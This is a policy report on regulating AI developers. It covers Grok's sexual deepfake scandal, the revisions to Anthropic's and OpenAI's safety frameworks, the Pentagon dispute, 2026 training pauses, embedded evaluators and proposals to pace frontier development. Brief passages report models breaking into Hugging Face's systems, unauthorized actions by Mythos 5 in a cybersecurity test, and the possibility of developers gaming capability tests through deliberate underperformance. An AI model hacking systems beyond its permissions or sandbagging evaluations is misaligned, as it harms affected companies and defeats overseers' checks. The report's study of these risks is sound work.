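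X then limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers. Sky News' *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation 'ongoing'* (2026) describes this as a response to political pressure. Particle.news' *X Curbs Grok Image Tools as UK Investigation Deepens* reported that X argued the change made users more accountable, while officials objected that X was making money from abuse. Both could be right, because a subscriber is easier to trace than an anonymous account, and the first safeguard X chose could also raise its revenue.

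Ofcom was not satisfied and opened a formal case on 12 January. Ofcom (2026) said it could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. In the most serious cases, it could ask a court to make internet providers block the site. According to Particle.news, some countries had already cut off access. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) lists Malaysia and Indonesia among the countries that had opened investigations or taken other regulatory action.

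Late on 14 January, xAI said it had restricted image editing for all Grok users, according to Muvija M's Reuters report, *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). Ofcom welcomed the change but kept its investigation open. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reported Musk's claim that Britain wanted to suppress free speech.

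X went from blaming users to restricting all of them within nine days of Ofcom's first contact. In December, xAI had given the tools to every X user despite repeated warnings from its own safety staff and a post with 27 million views. This is good evidence that outside pressure changed the company's behaviour, but much weaker evidence about which pressure did so, because the British case, the French investigation, the national blocks and the public outcry all came within about two weeks.

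App stores seem to have contributed little. Apple could have stopped new iPhone users from downloading Grok, but the app was rising in Apple's app rankings during the scandal.

The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, and Britain's privacy regulator opened one on 3 February. California's attorney general was also investigating by then. Meanwhile, xAI began recruiting more safety staff, including people to build software that detects abusive images and a manager to deal with the police.

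### A block that stops at the border

On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people on the platform to put them in revealing clothing, for any user. X also said it would block users from creating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. Siddiqui and colleagues then found that users in the United States could still make such images in the app.

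This did not necessarily break the promise, since xAI may have considered the images legal there. Musk had said Grok's operating principle was "to obey the laws of any given country or state". Under that principle, Grok restricts a user only as much as local law requires.

This case comes unusually close to isolating the effect of law, because the company, the managers and the model were the same in countries with the filter and countries without it. A filter that works in one country needs little extra development to work in another, so xAI would have saved almost nothing by leaving it off in the United States. Of the firm's gains and losses, only the profit from allowing the images and the expected penalty could differ much between countries, and the company's own wording linked the filter to the penalty.

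Even so, the United States had relevant laws too. California was already investigating xAI, and the regulators involved alleged violations of existing laws on fake intimate images and child abuse material. But the law covering American users was less certain or less strictly enforced, and xAI treated that as permission. Musk's stated belief in free speech could also explain why the company did no more than the law required.

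The American test also does not show how well the block worked elsewhere. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still generated sexualized images when users said outright that the people shown had not consented. The law therefore clearly influenced what xAI announced, but its effect on the number of images is unknown. To measure it, someone would have to send the same requests from London and New York on the same day and count the refusals.

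British law was changing when X promised to block images where they were illegal. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already an offence, but creating or requesting one became unlawful only on 6 February. Ofcom (2026) also said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, covers services where users share content with each other, and usually does not cover private exchanges with a chatbot. Read strictly, X's promise would not have covered a British user who made an intimate image of someone without consent in the Grok app in January and showed it to nobody.

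A block by country also depends on where the user is, and the victim may live somewhere else. Someone in Texas could use the app to digitally undress a woman in London. If the picture then appeared on X, British law would require X to protect people in Britain from seeing it, but Ofcom has said that the Act does not require platforms to limit what people in other countries see. In the two-firm game, users moved to the rival when a law covered only one developer, but here users in other countries did not have to change developer.

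### What was still there in June

The January restrictions did not remove the material. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Wired journalists found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Guides to getting round the filters were publicly available. The finding does not show how much the restrictions reduced the flow of such images, because the dozens that journalists found cannot be compared with an estimate of millions. Users can get round every developer's filters to some extent, but a company can still delete the resulting images from its own website.

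Clubic also reported that SpaceX, in a document for its planned stock market listing, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million. This figure resembles the expected penalty in Becker's analysis, but SpaceX published it after the events, so it does not show what xAI's managers expected to pay when they relaxed the rules in 2025. If they expected to pay much less, a more predictable penalty might have stopped them even if it was no larger.

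In July xAI sued a 67-year-old man in a Texas court, accusing him of using Grok to sexualize images of adults and children, according to 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026). Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) adds that xAI accused him of bypassing Grok's safeguards. The lawsuit fits X's position in January that users are to blame for what they request. But with one lawsuit after some 3 million images, each user has very little chance of being sued.

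### The French suspicion about motive

In March 2026, prosecutors in Paris told American authorities that the controversy "may have been deliberately generated in order to artificially boost the value" of X and xAI. SpaceX and xAI had merged by then, and the combined company planned to sell shares to the public in June. According to eNCA, Le Monde described posts in which Musk expressed delight at Grok's ability to undress people and shared a picture of himself in a bikini. The prosecutors interpret some of his posts as encouragement to make non-consensual images.

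This is a suspicion, and a simpler explanation for the posts is that Musk found the images funny and did not expect serious trouble. He described a February search of X's French offices and a summons to an interview as a "political attack". Fortune reported that he welcomed news that American justice officials had refused to help the French.

Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, did not appear for the interviews in April. In May, investigating judges took over the case, and the prosecutor asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and the companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). FOX 13 Seattle's *French prosecutors pursue charges against Elon Musk, X* reported that the suspected offences include complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of children. X and SpaceX did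 not immediately respond to requests for comment.

If the prosecutors are right about the motive, a penalty based on Grok's sales would be far too small. For a company worth €1 trillion, to take a round number, a rise of less than 0.05% in its value would offset legal costs of €460 million. To remove the gain from dropping a safeguard, a regulator would then have to count the effect on the share price, which is much harder to estimate than subscription revenue.

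### Eleven months without a ruling

Neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had reached a decision on Grok by early December 2026. The table shows the main cases.

| Case | Began in 2026 | Possible penalty | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom against X | 12 January | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Gathering evidence |
| European Commission against X | 26 January | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover | No decision |
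| Paris investigation of X, xAI and Musk | 2 January, when prosecutors added Grok's images to an older case | Two years in prison and €60,000 for the deepfake offence | With investigating judges since May |
| Virginia and Oregon against SpaceX and X | 23 November | For the courts to decide | Complaints filed |

In October Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) explains that Ofcom had found a fault in X's age checks, not directly related to the reports about Grok, that let some unverified accounts see pornography. X corrected the fault immediately, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without ruling on it. Ofcom must issue a provisional finding before it can impose a fine. It had not yet issued one on the illegal images, and it planned another update before the end of the year.

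X's rapid concessions may also have protected it from the harshest penalty, a court order blocking the service. Griffiths (2026) explains in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a parliamentary committee, that the regulator can seek such an order only while a service is still breaking the law. Ofcom could still fine X for what happened in January. But a company can profit from a dangerous feature for a few weeks, withdraw it when a regulator intervenes, and avoid a block unless the regulator can show that the breach continues.

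The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before it added Grok's functions to its network. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), which announced the investigation, said that these risks "seem to have materialised", but the Commission had not yet made a finding. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, and found that none assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material on X as a low risk.

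The Commission has fined X before, imposing €120 million in December 2025 over misleading verification badges and advertising practices, Euronews (2026) reported. Experts who spoke to DW questioned how hard the Commission would push the Grok case, and Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the American government to enforce the law less. The EU has meanwhile banned AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images, effective 2 December 2026.

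Virginia and Oregon accuse the companies of deliberately choosing weak guardrails to attract users to a product that lagged behind its rivals, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), which summarizes a Wired report. Virginia alleges that the companies saw a market opportunity in sexualized images of real people, including children.

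The complaints also cite safety instructions to presume that users act in good faith and not to assume that "teenage" or "girl" refers to a minor. If the instructions are genuine, xAI had a safeguard designed to act only on strong suspicion. The states also allege that xAI sent tens of thousands of incomplete reports to the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation, which could not act on 90% of them. No court has tested any of these claims yet. If the cases proceed, the states can demand internal messages from 2025, which might show whether managers weighed the extra users against the risk of penalties or did not think about the risk.

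## Voluntary safety commitments under competitive and customer pressure

xAI had published a safety framework before it gave its image tools to every X user. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, counted thirteen organisations with such frameworks in October 2025, and xAI was among them. Because frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes, xAI's may have had little bearing on fake nudes. They are still the most detailed safety promises that developers make. Except where a law makes part of a framework binding, its developer can rewrite it, and the temptation to do so is greatest when keeping the promise becomes expensive.

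### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause the development and release of its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of dangerous capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London nonprofit where Williams and colleagues work.)

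Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before it had to choose between pausing alone and falling behind.

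Some of Anthropic's promises still don't depend on what its rivals do. For example, it has promised to keep filters against chemical and biological weapons that are at least as strong as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This promise is cheap to keep because the newer generation of those filters costs little to run. Anthropic's promise to pause, which could cost it months of sales, is conditional.

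The conditions apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then waits until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
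- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It then waits until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

One careless competitor close behind would be enough to release Anthropic from both commitments. As in the two-firm game with bad publicity, a conditional promise can help two careful firms trust each other, but only if each can see what the other is doing. Anthropic expects that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell which situation it is in.

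### OpenAI's clause about riskier rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows the company to lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. The table compares this clause with Anthropic's policy before and after the change.

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
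|---|---|---|---|
| If a rival is less careful | May lower its safeguards | Need not delay its own models | May lower its safeguards |
| What it must establish | The rival has passed, or will soon pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Nothing about the rival, because delay is what requires evidence | The rival has released such a system, and lowering safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk |
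| What it must also do | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | Get approval from its board and a separate trust if it relies heavily on comparisons with rivals | Announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to prove it |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's current texts differ most when a developer cannot tell how careful its rivals are. OpenAI has to confirm "rigorously" that a rival has been careless before it lowers its own safeguards, so it must keep them in place while it is unsure. Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence that it is ahead or that its rivals are being careful. Without that evidence, it can continue.

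OpenAI's clause still allows a large drop in safeguards. Suppose most developers' safeguards rate 8 on a scale of 10, and one firm releases a dangerous model with safeguards that rate 2. OpenAI could lower its own to 3 and remain more protective than that firm. The only other condition would be that OpenAI itself judged that overall risk had not risen much.

Anthropic's old policy was also less strict than the company later suggested. In version 3.0, Anthropic says it made its earlier commitment "without regard to" what other developers did. But Williams and colleagues trace the clause about less careful rivals to October 2024, and even the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The February 2026 revision made what had been an exception the normal case.

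The blogger thezvi criticized the changes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, thinks the mistake was making such specific commitments, and he prefers public goals. Anthropic will now publish such goals and grade itself on them.

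Anthropic's strongest argument is that pausing alone might make the world less safe. In Gan's race model, however, one lab's near-total restraint substantially lowered the probability of catastrophe even though its rivals kept racing, which gives some reason to doubt the argument. For Anthropic to be right, the safety research it could do only by staying near the front of the race would have to lower that probability by more than such restraint would.

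### Measuring risk against competitors

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations consider, or seem to consider, how risky their models are relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The wording varies widely. Microsoft and Amazon refer to already available tools, which might include rival models. Google DeepMind may relax a model's security if public models with similar abilities have weaker security.

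Meta's definition could have the largest effect. A Meta model reaches the "critical" threshold only if some catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this definition could leave two equally dangerous models below the threshold, because an attacker who lost access to one could use the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

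Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained why they made the comparison. Both argued that once a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards, a stricter rule for their own models does little to lower the total risk. A terrorist whom Claude refuses could use the other model. Neither company cited cost or lost sales as a reason in its framework.

Williams and colleagues replied that this reasoning fails for accidents, because an unsafe model harms more people when more people use it. Suppose a rival's chatbot has 10 million users and gives one in 100,000 of them dangerous medical advice each year, which harms 100 people. If a larger developer with 50 million users lowers its safeguards to the same standard, another 500 people are harmed each year, even though the rival's chatbot was already available. Most of them were not looking for a less careful product and would never have switched.

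The argument is stronger for deliberate misuse, but it still requires the attacker to know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For example, a teenager trying to make a fake nude might give up when the app on their phone refuses, because switching is not easy enough.

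Each additional unsafe model may add to the risk that people lose control of an AI system. If each model independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of ten does so is about 9.6%. Every developer could still correctly describe its own contribution as small. Williams and colleagues compare the gradual rise in risk to water heating up around a frog that fails to notice.

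Developers also have trouble comparing their own models with competitors' models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. It would have known even less about a competitor's model, because a developer cannot see the tests a rival ran before release. Commercial pressure also gives a developer a reason to assume those tests were inadequate. Williams and colleagues suggest that lowering a safeguard could also hurt a developer in court, since a firm that once protected people from a risk would struggle to claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

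### A large customer demands fewer limits

The Pentagon tested a different Anthropic promise in the same week as the February revision. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

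In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and some kinds of surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law predated what AI had made possible. If he was right about the law, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would still permit some of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent.

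Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. Hegseth said that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and from firms that worked with the military. Alternatively, Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

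Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Congress created the label in 2010 to address the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon about five hours later, judging by the time stamp on Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026). Altman said it included human responsibility for the use of force and a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* called OpenAI's conditions "functionally identical" to those Anthropic had asked for.

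OpenAI's main clause was looser, however. According to its *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the Pentagon may use its models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI relied more on technical controls. It supplies the models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and runs its own classifiers to check that the military stays within the limits. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater".

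OpenAI's arrangement might work better than Anthropic's against a use that a classifier can recognize, because only OpenAI would notice it. It offers less protection against surveillance that is legal, or that an agency splits into requests resembling ordinary data analysis. Anthropic's refusal kept only Claude out of the disputed uses, much as a law that binds one firm leaves users free to switch to another.

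Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the label it received for its refusal cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That is far more than the contract was worth, though the estimate is Anthropic's own and the company gains from a high figure in this case. Penalties normally give a firm a financial reason to keep a safety mechanism, but here the government penalized a developer for keeping one.

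### What the courts decided

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the supply chain law. Lin noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The ruling therefore protects a developer from punishment that affects its whole business, but not from losing the customer whose demand it refused.

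Hegseth had also applied the label under a second law, and Anthropic challenged that decision in a different court. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision by two votes to one. The majority considered it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. It also rejected the claim of retaliation, Defense News reported.

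Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the courts decide the case, a developer that refuses a Pentagon demand may risk more than one contract.

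Anthropic may have been better placed to refuse than most developers, because a supplier with an ordinary product would have had less hope that the customer would come back. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting. On 4 March, after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei about a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

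In the same week, Anthropic gave up one promise and defended another despite serious consequences. The promise to pause concerned a future event, and keeping it could have set back the entire business while rivals moved ahead. The Pentagon's demand concerned two specific uses and came with a public deadline, so giving in would have been obvious to employees and customers. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that dropping the limits would contradict the values its founders had built the company on. Claude's downloads surged only after the refusal, so the surge can't explain the decision.

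### Pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI slowed its own work in August 2026, although it was competing with Anthropic and no law appears to have required the slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Several of the company's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, and it had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", a danger threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework.

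OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It also delayed many other research tasks involving Astra until it had moved them to more secure systems.

OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches, compared with about 1% for Anthropic's newer filters on customer requests. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Customers would not have noticed if OpenAI had skipped these measures.

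OpenAI had also paused earlier that summer. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

Anthropic also paused some training for several weeks, after incidents that included unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 in a British government cybersecurity test. It announced the pause at the start of September, about two weeks after OpenAI announced its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI therefore probably could not count on Anthropic pausing when it made its decision. The prisoner's dilemma would not predict such restraint, but Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for it when firms face a serious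 shared danger.

The pauses also made commercial sense. A developer whose models break into other companies' systems may lose business customers and face lawsuits, and both firms were reportedly preparing to go public. Two weeks is a short delay, even between close rivals. The hold on the largest run is stronger evidence, because OpenAI announced no date for lifting it.

Neither pause shows that written promises work. OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework, and Anthropic paused six months after withdrawing its promise to pause. Both companies acted after something had gone wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

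### Assessors inside the firms

Outsiders know about these pauses mainly because the companies announced them. If a developer promised to pause but quietly continued, a rival or a journalist would be unlikely to find out, so the developer would risk little damage to its reputation.

Both companies have since admitted outside assessors. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

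A resident assessor can compare what a company publishes with what its staff are doing. If Anthropic announced that it had stopped a training run, METR's assessors might see whether the run had stopped. They might also learn about a shortened test or an ignored warning while there was still time to correct it. An outside reviewer who receives a finished report has to rely much more on what the company chose to include.

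The companies keep some control over what the public learns. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish than METR. OpenAI's four assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks could matter a great deal if the finding concerned a model about to go on sale.

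Version 3.0 partly guards against excessive redaction. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and may redact trade secrets, private data or details that could help an attacker. If a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions are too extensive for readers to judge the risk themselves, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. The reviewer then publishes an opinion on the report's reasoning and on whether the redactions were justified.

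Anthropic chooses the reviewer, who may have no financial interest in the company. Its leaders also decide whether the cuts are large enough to require a review. Employees can see the full report and object, which makes it harder to hide an important omission.

Assessors can tell whether a company has broken a promise only if the promise is specific. Under the old policy, they could have checked whether Anthropic had the required safeguards and, if not, whether it had paused. Under the new one, they would have to judge whether the company believed that it had lost its lead, or whether its evidence about competitors was strong. Internal messages could help with the first question. METR's position inside both Anthropic and OpenAI could help with the second, if each company let METR tell the other what it had seen.

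## Agreements between competing developers

A developer that holds back alone loses sales to its rivals. If all developers keep to a joint limit, none falls behind. But each would still gain by breaking the agreement, as in the two-firm game, so a joint limit also needs enforcement.

The agreed limit has to be measurable, or the firms will argue about whether anyone has crossed it. Someone must be able to check compliance, and each firm must expect to lose more from a breach than it gains.

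Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same "in a verifiable manner", according to Lawfare, a legal publication.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The essay proposed three steps: placing evaluators inside every leading developer, setting common standards and speed limits among developers in democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

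President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

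On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would loosen the limits as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman want limits even on well-behaved AI because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

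| | Limit | Check | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | Common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Evaluators with access like an employee's | Left largely to governments |
| White House accord | Internal controls at each firm | Audits and board oversight | None in law |
| Paris Call | No common risk limits | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents | Damage to reputation |
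| Altman and Brockman | Evolving limits on capability | Developers show that their safeguards work before passing each limit | Damage to reputation |

### Finding a number to limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a yardstick a week before Altman and Brockman's post. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and perplexity measures how well it has learned to do so. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

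perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

In practice, n counts tokens rather than words. Suppose a model gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss.

Under Pachocki's proposal, each developer could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. OpenAI published its own record of loss to start the exchange. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, but a common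 limit would need a text that every developer could use and none had trained on, because a model predicts familiar text unusually well.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own loss record and three objections. The main one is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining, through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

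Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. A limit on pretraining alone would also push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

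Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they give developers more to argue about. If a model exceeded the limit on one measure but not the other three, the agreement would have to specify whether its developer must stop. A developer could also game a test of the finished model by training the model to do badly on it. An evaluator who watched the training would be more likely to notice this than one who received only the score.

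### Checks without penalties

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace and compares them to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can report that Anthropic broke a promise, but it cannot fine the company or stop a training run.

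Neither the accord nor the Paris Call penalizes a developer that breaks its commitments. Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Paris Call has no deadlines, and the phrase "where appropriate" allows a signatory to decide against outside testing of its newest model. Signing required little of the companies, so Google and Meta gained little by staying out. Their absence would matter much more if the signatories had agreed to delay their models.

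If an agreement has no formal penalty, the other firms can punish a breach by speeding up again, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms. This threat becomes less convincing as the number of firms grows, because one breach could release every firm from the limit, including those that had kept to it.

Both companies behind these proposals also want legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. OpenAI supports mandatory federal requirements and plans to develop voluntary standards with other developers in the meantime. A law could also apply to firms that refused to sign an agreement.

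### When restraint looks like collusion

Competition law limits what developers may agree among themselves. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. According to Lawfare, courts treat some of these, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up markets, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

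Two developers that share a method for detecting attacks run a fairly low legal risk, because each remains free to sell whatever it likes. Even so, ProMarket warned that an alliance of AI companies exchanging sensitive information could break the law. A common testing standard carries more risk if the firms also agree not to release a model that fails it. An agreement to stop developing certain models is riskier still, because it directly restricts what customers can buy, and Lawfare counts it among the hard cases.

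Competing developers may not be able to defend an agreement by pointing to its good motive. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the rule of reason does not allow firms to defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who argued that competition makes AI dangerous would face the same difficulty. They would do better to show that their agreement gave customers something desirable and otherwise unavailable, such as a model customers could trust to be safe.

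In EU law, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union explicitly prohibits anticompetitive agreements that limit or control "technical development". It allows an exception if an agreement improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal standard. AI developers who agreed to limit their technology could find it easier to qualify for the exception, because they would be holding back something that may cause harm, while the carmakers held back something that reduced it. The developers would still have to show that a weaker restriction would not be enough.

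Firms have few quick ways to find out whether a planned collaboration would break antitrust law. According to Just Security, American agencies often take months to give an opinion, and their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors no longer apply. The agencies asked for public comments on new guidance in February 2026, as the Mercatus Center noted in its response.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, on 18 September, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed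 it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk, and the decision to proceed without one as evidence of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

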